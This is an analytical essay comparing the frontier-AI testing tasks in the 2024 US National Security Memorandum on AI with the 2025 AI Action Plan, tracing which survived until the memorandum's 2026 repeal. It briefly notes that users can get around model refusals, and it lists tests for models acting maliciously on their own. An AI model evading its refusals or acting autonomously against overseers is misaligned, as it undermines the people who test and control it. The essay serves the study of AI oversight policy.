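# How much of the 2024 US National Security Memorandum on AI survived in the 2025 AI Action Plan

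## The two documents and the change of administration between them

National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25) is a directive on artificial intelligence that President Joe Biden signed on 24 October 2024. Most of it concerns how the United States should keep its lead in AI and how its armed forces and intelligence agencies should use it. One part concerns dangers from the AI that private companies build. It directs several agencies to develop tests of how much the most capable models could help someone plan a cyberattack or build a nuclear, radiological, chemical or biological weapon.

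Donald Trump succeeded Biden on 20 January 2025 and revoked the executive order at the centre of Biden's AI policy the same day. Six months later, on 23 July 2025, the Trump White House published "Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan". The White House presented the plan as a break with Biden's approach, but near the end the plan recommends that the government evaluate the same kind of models as the 2024 memorandum covered, for much the same dangers. The government looks for those dangers through a testing programme of agencies, tests, reports and working links with companies. Neither document makes clear how much of that programme survived the change of president.

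### Frontier models and how testers examine them

The White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) defines a frontier AI model as a general-purpose system near the best performance of its time, judged by public benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) or similar assessments. The definition sets no fixed threshold for size or computing power, so a model that qualified in 2024 no longer qualifies once better ones overtake it.

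*The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, contrasts general-purpose models with older AI systems, which mostly did one job each, such as recognising faces. The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini perform well across a far wider range of tasks, and that breadth is useful to attackers too. A model that is good at finding mistakes in its user's software can also look for them in other people's, and one that explains chemistry to students may also explain it to someone planning a poisoning. Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons have always required scarce knowledge and skill, and officials feared that a model could supply some of what an attacker lacked. They also worried about system autonomy, a model's capacity to carry out long or harmful courses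 of action without human direction.

The government had little inside knowledge with which to judge these fears. Private companies were leading the development of AI, as Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said when he presented the memorandum. Even the companies cannot tell what a model is able to do just by looking inside it. Trump's advisers made the same point in their plan, archived as AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), which says that engineers understand such systems at a high level but often cannot explain why a model gave a particular answer. Testers therefore have to run the model and observe what it does.

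To test a model for a dangerous capability, testers break a harmful task into parts they can safely give the model. In an automated evaluation, a program gives the model many questions or exercises and scores the results. An exercise for cyberattack might be a practice computer network with a planted weakness, where the model succeeds if it retrieves a hidden file. In red-teaming, people with relevant expertise act as attackers, questioning the model themselves and following up on promising answers. Biden asked the Department of Energy to prepare to use both methods in its nuclear work. He also wanted its testers to try models without significant modification and, where appropriate, after fine-tuning, which means further training on selected material. Testing after fine-tuning matters because developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and a refusal is weak evidence that a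 model lacks the knowledge, since a determined user may find a way around it.

Some of this testing can be done in an ordinary office, but some requires secret information. For example, nobody can grade a model's account of how a nuclear weapon works without knowing the correct account. Cleared staff do this classified testing in secure facilities, using secret threat information or weapons data. Both kinds of testing require access to the model. Pre-deployment testing, which happens before a model is released, depends on the developer granting early access. The memorandum left that choice to the developer, and officials call this voluntary testing.

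### What a memorandum and an action plan are

The strongest of these instruments is a statute, a law that Congress passes. Congress can use one to set up an office, impose duties on companies and authorise spending. A statute stays in force under any president until Congress changes it.

An executive order is a written document that a president uses to direct policy. The Constitution does not mention such orders, and no statute gives the president a general power to issue them (Richards 2021, *Executive Orders*), but lawyers accept the power as inherent in the office. Executive orders mainly direct the agencies that answer to the president, and the next president can cancel one with a signature.

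A national security memorandum is a type of presidential directive. *Presidential Directives on Cybersecurity and AI* (2025), by the privacy advocacy group EPIC, traces these directives to policy papers of the National Security Council, the president's forum for security matters. Administrations tend to rename them. George W. Bush issued National Security Presidential Directives, Barack Obama issued Presidential Policy Directives, and Joe Biden issued 25 National Security Memoranda. The last of Biden's memoranda, NSM-25, was the first about AI.

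National security directives differ from executive orders mostly in paperwork and secrecy. The law requires the government to print executive orders of general application in the Federal Register, as the Congressional Research Service (2019) notes, while directives can stay unpublished or classified. NSM-25 is public but has a classified annex. A specialist quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *What's the Difference Between an Executive Order and a Directive?* (2013) said that the National Security Council's staff keep directives in their files, and doubted whether they are kept anywhere else.

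A presidential directive has the same legal force as an executive order. *Legal Effectiveness of a Presidential Directive, as Compared to an Executive Order* (2000), an opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, concluded that legal effect depends on the substance of the president's decision, not the document's label. It cited a 1945 opinion that treated a letter from Franklin Roosevelt as a directive with the force of law. It also concluded that a directive continues to bind agencies after the president who issued it leaves office, until a president changes it or unless the directive's text provides otherwise.

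The last section of NSM-25 limits that force. Agencies had to carry out the memorandum only as far as existing law and congressional funding allowed. It created no right that anyone could enforce in court, so an outsider could not sue an agency for missing a deadline. Trump's orders contain the same provisions.

An action plan has no settled legal form. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) states that its objective is to "articulate policy recommendations" that the administration can deliver. A typical section opens with a few paragraphs of argument and ends with a list headed "Recommended Policy Actions", many of which name an agency to take the lead. Three of Trump's advisers signed the text, while Trump's own name appears under a quotation at the front rather than as a signature. A recommendation from the White House still carries weight with officials whom the president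 can dismiss. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser and one of the three signatories, expected agencies to carry out the plan's policies within six to twelve months, according to the law firm Akin Gump's summary, *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders*. But an agency that ignored a recommendation would disappoint its superiors without disobeying an order.

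### From Executive Order 14110 to the action plan

Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* on 30 October 2023. The order, which fills 36 pages of the Federal Register, opens with the claim that AI holds "promise and peril" and lists risks to national security alongside fraud, discrimination and lost jobs. Section 4.8 called for a separate memorandum on AI and national security, which Biden's national security staff then developed.

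The resulting memorandum, NSM-25, came almost exactly a year later. Biden addressed it to 26 senior officials, from the vice president to the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency. Its three objectives were to lead the world in developing safe AI, to use powerful AI for national security, and to shape international rules for AI. Officials told CSIS that they had taken inspiration from the founding strategy papers of the early Cold War. The memorandum was nearly 40 pages long when the White House released it, and takes up 21 pages in the government's official compilation. Section 3.3, which contains the testing tasks, takes up about five of those 21 pages. One senior official called the memorandum "a formal charter" for the AI Safety Institute, a small Commerce Department body that was to be AI companies' main contact for testing.

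Biden had less than three months left in office when he signed NSM-25. On his first day back, Trump signed the White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025), titled "Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions". It cancelled 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda, according to a later Trump order, the White House's *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*. These included Executive Order 14110 but not NSM-25, even though that order had called for the memorandum and supplied some of its definitions. Trump did not repeal the memorandum until June 2026, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026).

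Three days after the revocation, on 23 January 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence". The order (Federal Register, 2025) makes it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" for the sake of human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. Trump gave his science adviser, his special adviser for AI and crypto, and his national security adviser 180 days to write a plan for achieving this, and told them to review what agencies had done under Biden's revoked order.

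Kratsios, David Sacks and Marco Rubio held those posts when the plan appeared and were its three signatories. The national security adviser's office was thus involved in both documents, under different presidents. Wikipedia's *AI Action Plan* names Dean Ball, then a senior policy adviser in the White House science office, as the main staff drafter.

The plan runs to 24 numbered pages in the White House edition and contains more than 90 policy actions, by the count in Katten's *White House Reveals AI Action Plan*, another law firm's note. It groups them under three "pillars": innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. It says that Trump rescinded Biden's "dangerous actions on day one", and that Executive Order 14110 had "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime". Much of the plan concerns data centres, electricity, exports and the removal of rules. The sections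 on evaluating frontier models for national security risks and on biosecurity are the last of its thirty, though their position is probably little indication of their importance. Ford (2025) observed in *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* that the plan treats dominance in AI as the foundation of national security. The plan's introduction lists guarding against misuse, theft and unforeseen risks among the principles that cut across all three pillars.

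Federal policy continued to change after July 2025. Klare's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (2026) describes an administration that first gave companies considerable freedom and then became more cautious, issuing two directives in June 2026. These were the memorandum that replaced NSM-25 and Executive Order 14409, on AI and security. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* points out that some of the tasks in Executive Order 14409 resemble those in the order Trump had revoked on his first day. A comparison that stopped at the plan's publication would therefore miss much of what happened to the testing programme.

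### Four ways to ask whether a task survived

"Survived" can mean at least four things when the subject is a government task. For each of the tasks that Biden set in 2024, one can ask:

1. Does the later text contain a counterpart?
2. Does anything legally require an agency to do it?
3. Does some body have the staff, expertise, facilities and access to models to do it?
4. Did anyone actually do it?

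The first question can be answered by reading the two documents, but the answer is seldom a simple yes or no. The plan could name the same hazard as the memorandum but assign it to a different agency, or keep a test but drop the deadline and report that went with it.

A task from the memorandum can have a counterpart in the plan without remaining legally binding, because the plan's recommendations bind nobody. A task could also disappear from White House policy papers and still be a legal order, because under the Office of Legal Counsel's reasoning NSM-25 stayed in force until Trump repealed it.

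A president can order an agency to build a testing laboratory, but the agency also needs money from Congress and staff who know both weapons and machine learning. The Institute for Law & AI, a research group, argued in its commentary on the plan that the government needs personnel and expertise as well as legal authorities to guard against the risks from advanced AI. Conversely, an office may keep its experts and its agreements with companies after the order that set it to work is no longer in force.

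Because testing is voluntary, even a capable office may test nothing if a developer declines to hand over its model. The office may also test a great deal without any order, if the developer is willing and the agency's general powers already cover the work. The gap between duty and practice is therefore wider than it would be under a licensing law, where a company would need the government's approval before release.

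The fourth question is the hardest to answer from outside government. Biden told the agencies to send their findings to the president through the national security adviser, and did not require a public version. Much of the nuclear, chemical and biological work is classified. The lack of a published evaluation is therefore weak evidence that no test was run, especially for hazards where the tests themselves draw on weapons secrets.

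## The 2024 tasks and the 2025 recommendations side by side

Section 3.3 of NSM-25 contains 24 tasks, if each separate product or continuing duty counts as one. The White House text gives deadlines for 13 of them, each as a number of days after signature. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *The 2024 National Security Memorandum on AI* counted 30 directives with explicit deadlines in the whole memorandum and noted that they do not appear in date order.

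Two of the section 3.3 tasks fell due on 21 February 2025 (120 days), five on 22 April (180 days), one on 22 May (210 days), one on 21 June (240 days), three on 21 July (270 days) and the last on 17 April 2026 (540 days). *President Biden Signs First National Security Memorandum Focused on AI*, a note by the law firm Alston & Bird, also gives 22 April for the 180-day limit.

Biden signed the memorandum twelve days before the 2024 presidential election, and the first deadline in section 3.3 fell a month after he left office, so Trump's officials inherited the whole timetable. When they published their plan on 23 July 2025, twelve of the thirteen deadlines had passed, and the first yearly reports to the President had been due two days earlier. The body of the plan never mentions NSM-25, so seeing what carried over requires comparing the two lists task by task.

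### The general testing and reporting tasks

Biden's memorandum put the AI Safety Institute in charge of unclassified testing of frontier models for the whole government, covering cyber, biological and chemical dangers among others. The Energy Department would lead on nuclear risk, and agencies with secret knowledge would add their own classified tests. Agencies considering an AI system for national security use, not the institute, were responsible for checking that system. The institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency, and Commerce renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025.

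The institute's most concrete task was to test, by 22 April 2025, at least two frontier models before their developers released them. It had to check whether a model could help with offensive cyber operations, speed up work on biological or chemical weapons, carry out malicious behaviour on its own, or automate the making of other models able to do these things, and it could add other dangers it identified. It was to share the results and any appropriate remedies with the national security adviser, other agencies and the developer before release, while the developer could still retrain the model, add safeguards or delay the release. This timing matters most when the developer intends to publish the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), because nobody can recall them afterwards.

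This order required the institute only to "pursue" the testing, "subject to private sector cooperation", so it could have complied by asking, even if every company refused. The target of two models was also modest. Covington's *White House Issues National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024), another law firm's account, notes that the institute had announced agreements with two American AI companies that August, giving it access to each company's major new models before and after release.

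Companies test their own models too, and the institute had until the same date in April to issue guidance for them. The guidance had to cover five topics:

- how to measure capabilities relevant to biological and chemical weapons or to automated cyberattack;
- how to address harms to society, such as people using models to harass or impersonate others;
- how to prevent misuse;
- how to test whether safeguards work;
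- how to manage risk at each stage, from before development to release.

It applied to "dual-use foundation models", Executive Order 14110's term for large general-purpose models that could pose a serious risk to security. NIST had published draft guidelines on the misuse of such models in July 2024, as Covington notes, and the new guidance was to build on that work.

The institute's third task due in April was to develop benchmarks or other methods for measuring a model's ability in science, mathematics, coding and general reasoning, or to recommend existing ones. Biden's staff considered these general abilities likely to be relevant to national security, and general benchmarks are easier to run than tests that involve weapons knowledge.

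The other general tasks covered the handling of test results. Any agency that ran or paid for a safety test of an AI system had to send the results to the testing institute within 30 days of finishing it, as far as the rules on secret information allowed. If the institute or another agency concluded that someone could use a model to significantly harm public safety, the institute would tell the developer and pass on any advice about reducing the risk.

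The institute also had to report to the President at least once a year on what the assessments had found, whether it had thought any fixes necessary, how well those fixes had worked and whether the testing methods were adequate. The Energy Department had to give the President a similar yearly assessment of its nuclear and radiological tests.

Suppose cyber specialists at one agency finished testing a model in March. Under these duties, the institute would have their results by April and could compare them with its own. If the finding was serious, the developer would hear about it from one office instead of several. The President would see a summary in the next yearly report, along with the testers' opinion of how good their tests were. That opinion is useful because a reassuring result from a weak test can mislead.

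### The plan's evaluation and biosecurity actions

The plan covers the same topics mainly in two short sections at its end. *Noteworthy* (2025), an annotated excerpt from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, reproduces both in full but omits other sections, including those on building an "AI evaluations ecosystem" and on the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. Those two omitted sections also contain counterparts to tasks in section 3.3, so a comparison needs the complete White House edition.

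The plan's section on evaluating frontier models says that the most powerful systems may soon pose new risks in areas such as cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive (CBRNE) weapons. Section 3.3 does not mention explosives. The plan also argues for testing on the grounds that American companies lead, so the dangers in their models are likely to preview what foreign adversaries will soon have. Section 3.3 does not give this reason. Caleb Withers, one of the CNAS annotators, welcomed the recognition that the government can learn about more from evaluations than the direct risks of the models it tests.

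The Action Plan then recommends four actions. The broadest is for the testing institute to lead evaluations of frontier AI systems for national security risks "in partnership with frontier AI developers", with help from agencies that have expertise in cyber and CBRNE risks. The institute would also lead assessments of adversaries' AI systems. Federal agencies, including the institute and the Energy and Defense Departments, would prioritize recruiting leading AI researchers so that the government could keep offering up-to-date evaluations. Finally, the institute, national security agencies and research institutions would together "build, maintain, and update as necessary" national security evaluations.

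The three biosecurity actions begin with nucleic acid synthesis, the manufacture of DNA or RNA to order. Every institution that receives federal research money would have to use suppliers that screen the requested sequences and verify customers' identities. The government would enforce this rule instead of relying on voluntary statements of compliance. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy would also bring government and industry together to design a way for suppliers to share data about potentially fraudulent or malicious customers. Hopkins's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* explains that a buyer can split a dangerous sequence into fragments and order them from different companies, none of which can see the other orders.

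The biosecurity list ends with the recommendation to build, maintain and update evaluations, repeated word for word from the list under the evaluation heading, so the seven actions contain only six distinct recommendations. The repeated sentence doesn't mention biology. Hopkins, writing for the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, treats it as a separate biosecurity provision and urges the institute to concentrate on pandemic-level dangers because it could not sustain dozens of costly biological tests. That reading is reasonable given the heading, but the repetition may also be an editing mistake.

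Only some of the six recommendations have roots in section 3.3. The recommendation to evaluate frontier systems with their developers clearly does, as does the one to build and maintain the tests. Hopkins also connects the first of these to a similar provision in the memorandum. The two recommendations on DNA and RNA orders overlap with one of Biden's biosecurity tasks, but Hopkins traces the condition on federal funding to Executive Order 14110, by way of Trump's Executive Order 14292. The recruitment recommendation corresponds to hiring provisions elsewhere in the memorandum. The recommendation to assess adversaries' systems has no equivalent among the 24 tasks.

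### Matching each task to a counterpart

A comparison of this kind needs a rule for deciding what counts as a match. The test applied below is what would happen if agencies carried out the plan's recommendations exactly as written:

- **Full:** they would produce the main things that the 2024 task asked for.
- **Partial:** they would produce some of them.
- **None:** they would produce none of them, even if the subject is related.

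Deadlines and legal force do not affect the score. If they did, hardly any task could score above partial, and the scores would be a poor measure of content. A change of agency alone does not lower the score. Only the plan's recommended actions count, since its explanatory paragraphs contain no requests for action. The actions can come from any part of the plan.

| Agency in 2024 | Product or duty | Deadline | Counterpart in the plan | Match |
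|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing institute | Main government contact for AI companies on voluntary testing | None | Institute leads evaluations in partnership with developers | Partial |
| Testing institute | Lasting capacity for unclassified testing before release | None | Institute leads evaluations; agencies build and maintain tests | Partial |
| Testing institute | Tests of at least two frontier models before release | 22 April 2025 | Institute leads evaluations; no number or timing | Partial |
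| Testing institute | Guidance for developers on testing and managing risk | 22 April 2025 | None | None |
| Testing institute | Benchmarks or other methods for general capabilities | 22 April 2025 | Agencies build and maintain tests; NIST leads work on measurement | Full |
| Testing institute | Telling developers when the government finds a model dangerous | None | None | None |
| Testing institute | Report to the President on findings, fixes and methods | 21 July 2025, then yearly | None | None |
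| All agencies that run or fund tests | Results sent to the testing institute | 30 days after each test | None | None |
| National Security Agency | Capacity for classified cyber testing | 21 February 2025 | Institute evaluates cyber risks with expert agencies | Partial |
| Energy | Capacity for nuclear and radiological testing | 21 February 2025 | Institute evaluates CBRNE risks with expert agencies | Partial |
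| Energy | First nuclear and radiological evaluations, within 30 days of receiving a model | 22 April 2025 | Institute evaluates CBRNE risks with expert agencies | Partial |
| Energy | Assessment of those evaluations for the President | 21 July 2025, then yearly | None | None |
| Homeland Security | Applying the institute's guidance to critical infrastructure | Ongoing | Homeland Security sets up an AI threat-sharing centre with the institute | Partial |
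| Energy, Homeland Security, testing institute | Roadmap for classified chemical and biological evaluations | 22 May 2025 | None | None |
| Homeland Security | Expertise and threat information for those evaluations | Ongoing | Agencies with CBRNE expertise work with the institute | Partial |
| Energy | Pilot project able to run classified chemical and biological tests | 21 July 2025 | None | None |
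| Defense, Health, Energy, Homeland Security, National Science Foundation | Computing and AI tools for biosafety and biosecurity | 21 June 2025 | Screening of DNA and RNA orders; data sharing between suppliers | Partial |
| Agencies that release biological or chemical models | Following the institute's safety guidance | Once the guidance appears | None | None |
| National Science Foundation | Talks with universities and publishers on standards for publishing biological and chemical models and data | 22 April 2025 | None | None |
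| White House science, security and pandemic offices | Guidance on biological and chemical research done by computer | 17 April 2026 | None | None |
| Eight agencies | Research on AI safety and trustworthiness | Ongoing | Research programme on interpretability and control | Partial |
| The same eight agencies | Research on security, robustness and reliability | Ongoing | Research programme on control and robustness | Full |
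| Defense, Homeland Security, FBI, National Security Agency | Public guidance on AI security flaws and threats | Ongoing | Homeland Security guidance for companies on the same subject | Full |
| Defense, Energy, intelligence agencies | Considering how AI affects declassification and anonymised data | At regular policy reviews | None | None |

By these rules, 3 of the 24 tasks have a full counterpart, 10 have a partial one and 11 have none. The 13 tasks with fixed dates were somewhat less likely than the rest to have a counterpart. One has a full counterpart, five have a partial one and seven have none.

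So a little over half of section 3.3 left some trace in the plan. Similarly, *On AI security risks, US plan shows overlap between Trump, Biden* (Whitford, 2025) found "a certain continuity" in the study and testing of advanced models, although Trump had just attacked Biden's "crazy rules". The count should not carry too much weight, however, because it treats a standing capacity to test frontier models as equal to a reminder about declassification.

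Seven of the ten partial matches in the table rest mainly on one sentence of the plan, which recommends that the testing institute evaluate frontier systems in partnership with developers. Biden had divided that work into separate tasks for the institute, the National Security Agency, the Energy Department and Homeland Security. Trump's advisers combined it into one action and left the institute to find the "other agencies with relevant expertise". If the institute and those agencies act on the recommendation energetically, they could do most of the testing in section 3.3, but they could also satisfy its wording by evaluating one model for one danger.

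None of the four tasks for passing on results has a counterpart in the plan. The plan recommends that the testing institute hold meetings at least twice a year for federal agencies and researchers to share lessons about building evaluations, but agencies could attend without sharing their results. It also recommends that agencies share known AI vulnerabilities with private companies. These are flaws that let an attacker interfere with an AI system, whereas Biden wanted developers to hear about models whose capabilities made them dangerous. The plan does not call for the testing institute or the Energy Department to write a report for the President or anyone else.

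For chemical and biological weapons, the plan similarly calls for evaluations but omits the roadmap and pilot project that were to prepare for classified testing. It also has no counterpart to Biden's tasks on scientific publishing and computer-based research. On DNA and RNA orders, though, the plan goes further than section 3.3 in one respect. Biden told agencies to support work on screening algorithms, while the plan would require federally funded institutions to buy from suppliers that screen orders.

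All three full matches draw on parts of the plan outside the evaluation and biosecurity sections. For benchmarks, the plan makes a general recommendation on building tests and adds a programme of measurement science led by NIST and other science agencies. For robustness, it recommends a research programme led by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, with the testing institute and the National Science Foundation. The programme would study control systems for AI, resistance to inputs designed to make a model fail, and interpretability, which is research into why a model gives a particular answer. Bullock (2025), in *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, expected each of the plan's three actions in this area to help with the security of frontier AI. For public guidance on security flaws, Homeland Security would issue advice to companies and keep it current.

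A reader using the shortened CNAS copy would find only one full match, on robustness research. CNAS cut the sections containing the measurement programme and the Homeland Security guidance, and the remaining text would support only partial scores for benchmarks and public guidance.

### Two scores that another reader could change

Giving the institute a lasting capacity to test models before release is probably the most important of the 24 tasks, and its score is debatable. There is a decent case for calling it a full match, because the plan keeps the same institute in the lead and names the same cyber, chemical and biological dangers. Under the plan, agencies would build and maintain tests, which implies a permanent effort, and recruit researchers to run them. A partnership with developers would also be a natural way to get early access to their models. Withers read the plan as "doubling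 down" on the institute's central role in evaluating national security risks.

The score is partial because the AI Action Plan's evaluation section never recommends testing models before release. The institute could fully follow the recommendation by testing models already on sale. It would still learn about their dangers, and developers might still fix some of them, but anyone with an account could already be using the dangerous capabilities. Timing was one of the main parts of the task, because the National Security Memorandum distinguished testing before release from testing afterwards and asked for a lasting capacity to test before release. The plan also lists fewer dangers, leaving out system autonomy.

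Guidance for developers could also move from none to partial. The plan recommends that NIST, including the testing institute, publish guidelines and resources to help federal agencies run their own evaluations. Developers could use them too, because a sound method for testing a model works the same way in a company as in an agency. Someone who cares more about the content of the guidance than its intended audience could reasonably count this as part of what Biden requested.

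But the purposes differ. The plan's guidelines would help agencies decide whether an AI system suits their missions and complies with existing law. Biden's guidance was meant to tell developers how to measure whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, how to build safeguards against that and how to manage the risk from the start of development. An agency that buys a finished product does not control most of this process. If NIST did only what the plan recommends, developers might find no advice on those steps.

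Changing both scores would give 4 full matches, 10 partial matches and 10 tasks with no match. The broad result would stay the same, and the four tasks about passing on results would still have no counterpart.

A few other entries also involve judgment. The role of main contact for AI companies counts as a partial match because the plan has the institute partner with developers but doesn't make it their main point of contact. Hopkins points out that the press release announcing CAISI describes its role in more detail than the plan does. Someone comparing all of the administration's statements, not just the two documents, could therefore justify a higher score.

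### Orders with dates and recommendations without them

The two documents differ more in form than in content, and the scores don't measure form. A typical task in section 3.3 specifies who must act, what they must produce and by when, and often who must receive it. For nuclear risk, the Energy Department had until February 2025 to set up its testing, until April to complete its first evaluations and until July to send an assessment to the President. The plan mentions nuclear and radiological weapons only as part of an abbreviation. Its evaluation action does not name the Energy Department, which appears in the evaluation section only in the list of places that should recruit AI researchers.

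None of the seven evaluation and biosecurity actions has a date. They include six different recommendations, of which the testing institute is named to lead two and the Office of Science and Technology Policy one. The other three, on recruitment, building tests and the screening rule for federally funded institutions, have no named lead. The screening rule has the firmest language of the six, calling to "require" and to create "enforcement mechanisms", but it names no agency to do either. The twice-yearly meetings on building evaluations are the closest thing to a timetable in the plan's work on testing.

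Biden's orders were often cautious, which makes the contrast with the 2025 recommendations less sharp. The National Security Agency "shall develop" its capacity for classified cyber testing, but the Energy Department "shall seek to develop" its nuclear equivalent, and the National Science Foundation "shall seek to convene" scientists and publishers. Several other duties apply only "as appropriate", and the task on declassification only requires agencies to consider the subject. An agency could meet some of these deadlines while producing very little.

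Besides the reports on test results, the memorandum required seven departments and other bodies, including Commerce and Energy, to give the President a detailed account of what they had done about every task assigned to them, with a plan for further action. The first accounts were due on 21 July 2025, the same day as the first reports on test results, and more were to follow every year for at least five years. The Action Plan contains no such requirement.

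The AI Action Plan described its goals as suitable for "near-term execution". Bullock, who liked much of the plan, thought its value would depend on how executive orders and agencies carried it out. The plan left the testing institute and its partners to decide which frontier models to test, how often, whether before or after release, and who would see the results.

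## Legal force, from January 2025 to the repeal of June 2026

The plan's recommendations were not binding, so any legal duty on agencies to test frontier models in 2025 had to come from another source, most obviously NSM-25. That memorandum stayed in force until 5 June 2026, more than sixteen months into Trump's term.

### How a president ends a predecessor's memorandum

A new president can generally amend, repeal or replace inherited directives, as the Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Directives* explains, but some last for decades. A few of George H. W. Bush's were still in effect under Biden, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *National Security and LGBTQI+ Rights*.

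*The National Security Memo on AI* (Shaw, 2025), a post for the Institute for Law & AI, set out Trump's options in January 2025. He could rescind all of NSM-25 or repeal only some provisions, using either a new memorandum or an executive order. He could also leave the text alone and informally tell agency heads to stop or change their work on parts of it. Such an instruction may leave no public trace. Because outsiders could not sue, an agency that quietly dropped a task at the White House's request would have risked little.

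### Why NSM-25 outlived Executive Order 14110

The revocation of Executive Order 14110 did not revoke NSM-25. The White House text of the memorandum opens by stating that it fulfils section 4.8 of the order, but that section only requested a document. Once Biden signed the memorandum, it was a presidential directive in its own right.

Trump's first-day order, as printed in the Federal Register, revokes several presidential memoranda by name, but not NSM-25. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum on Organization of the National Security Council* (2025), issued the same day, announced that a new series had replaced National Security Memoranda as the instrument for communicating presidential decisions. This changed the form of future decisions but did not cancel Biden's 25 memoranda as a group. In the same paragraph, Trump revoked NSM-2 by name, which would have been unnecessary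 if the whole series had lapsed.

Revoking the AI executive order weakened the memorandum, which relied on the order for definitions and cited it as one source of Homeland Security's duties. Officials could still look up the old definitions, but much of the related policy was gone. The National Law Review's *The Impact of AI Executive Order's Revocation Remains Uncertain* reported that in January 2025 lawyers were still assessing the revocation's full effect, and pointed to a review that Trump had just ordered.

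### The reviews of early 2025

Executive Order 14179 required that review. The three advisers who were to write the action plan also had to identify any actions taken under Executive Order 14110 that might obstruct the new policy of AI dominance. Agency heads would then suspend, revise or rescind those actions, or propose doing so.

On any natural reading, that review covers a memorandum written to satisfy section 4.8. But under the text in the Federal Register, agency heads were to deal with "agency actions", and an agency head cannot rescind a president's directive. The reviewers could have had agencies withdraw guidance or projects begun under NSM-25, though only Trump could end the memorandum.

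Trump's first-day order also required the national security adviser to review every National Security Memorandum that Biden had issued and recommend which to rescind within 45 days, by 6 March 2025. On 14 March, Trump signed Executive Order 14236, which cancelled 18 more of Biden's actions. The White House list includes NSM-3, on the national security workforce, and NSM-18, on arms transfers, but not NSM-25, the AI memorandum.

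The administration could move quickly against a memorandum it disliked. In February it had repealed NSM-20, which required countries receiving American arms to give assurances that they were following international law (JNS, *Trump rescinds Biden-era rule linking arms sales and human rights*). The White House does not appear to have published any finding about NSM-25. Its advisers may have wanted to keep the memorandum or wait for a replacement, or they may have had more urgent things to do.

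NSM-20 appears in neither of the published lists, so they should also be read with caution. A memorandum could evidently be repealed by some other route. The best evidence that NSM-25 had not been repealed that way is that Trump formally rescinded it in June 2026, which he would have had little reason to do if it were already out of force.

Agencies may not have been carrying out the memorandum even while it remained in force. The White House, which was responsible for enforcing its deadlines, had announced a break with Biden's AI policy and may not have objected when an agency missed the April 2025 deadline. An agency's legal duty to test is a reason to look for evidence of testing, but it doesn't show that any testing took place.

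### How the January 2025 forecast turned out

Shaw counted more than 80 mandatory tasks in NSM-25 and predicted what would happen to the main groups. The predictions were Shaw's own, not the institute's. Trump later repealed the whole memorandum, so any prediction that a provision would survive was literally wrong. A fairer test is whether the provision's subject reappeared in the plan or in NSPM-11, the memorandum that replaced NSM-25.

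| Provisions | Shaw's forecast | Position by June 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias and discrimination | Likely repeal | Repealed; NSPM-11 instead forbids embedding "ideological bias" | Right |
| Testing, standards and risk management | May survive, but full repeal possible | Plan recommends testing frontier models; NSPM-11 mainly covers systems the government uses | Partly right |
| Foreign threats to American AI | Likely to continue or expand, perhaps with more focus on China | NSPM-11 orders intelligence work on foreign AI and help for companies against theft, without naming China | Mostly right |
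| Energy and computing | Likely to continue or expand | One of the plan's three pillars; NSPM-11 orders a computing roadmap | Right |
| Recruiting AI specialists | Likely to continue | NSPM-11 orders faster hiring and a reserve of outside experts | Right |
| Skilled immigration | Uncertain | Nothing in NSPM-11 | No prediction to score |

This is a good record, but the forecast about testing was the most hedged, and almost any outcome would have been consistent with it. Shaw thought Trump might leave most of the testing provisions in place because they put no mandatory obligations on companies, unlike Biden's 2023 order, which had used the Defense Production Act to make companies report to the government. But Shaw also thought the provisions or the entire memorandum could be dropped if supporters of deregulation prevailed.

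Shaw's reasoning was better than the hedge suggests. Federal policy on frontier models did remain voluntary, and the Congressional Research Service still described it that way in July 2026. Shaw also saw that the administration might find it more convenient to repeal everything and replace provisions as needed than to remove only the provisions it disliked, which is how NSM-25 ended.

### What replaced NSM-25

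Trump signed NSPM-11 on 5 June 2026, three days after Executive Order 14409, which deals with the cyber capabilities of frontier models. Section 3(f) of NSPM-11 "rescinds and replaces National Security Memorandum-25 and associated guidance". The memorandum does not define "associated guidance". The phrase almost certainly covers the separate framework that told national security agencies how to govern their own use of AI, since Trump ordered a new governance policy within 90 days. It is unclear whether it also covers technical guidance that NIST wrote for AI developers.

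The official reasons for the repeal had little to do with testing. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) says that NSM-25 burdened AI adoption with "ideological mandates" and left the armed forces dependent on single vendors. The claim about vendors is hard to reconcile with the 2024 text, whose procurement provisions were meant to make it easier for inexperienced companies to compete and to give the government a wide range of systems to choose from.

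Experts quoted in Breaking Defense's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* traced NSPM-11 to the Pentagon's recent dispute with the AI company Anthropic, which had tried to limit how the government used its models. The White House may therefore have repealed the testing tasks in section 3.3 mainly because they were in the same document as provisions it wanted to remove.

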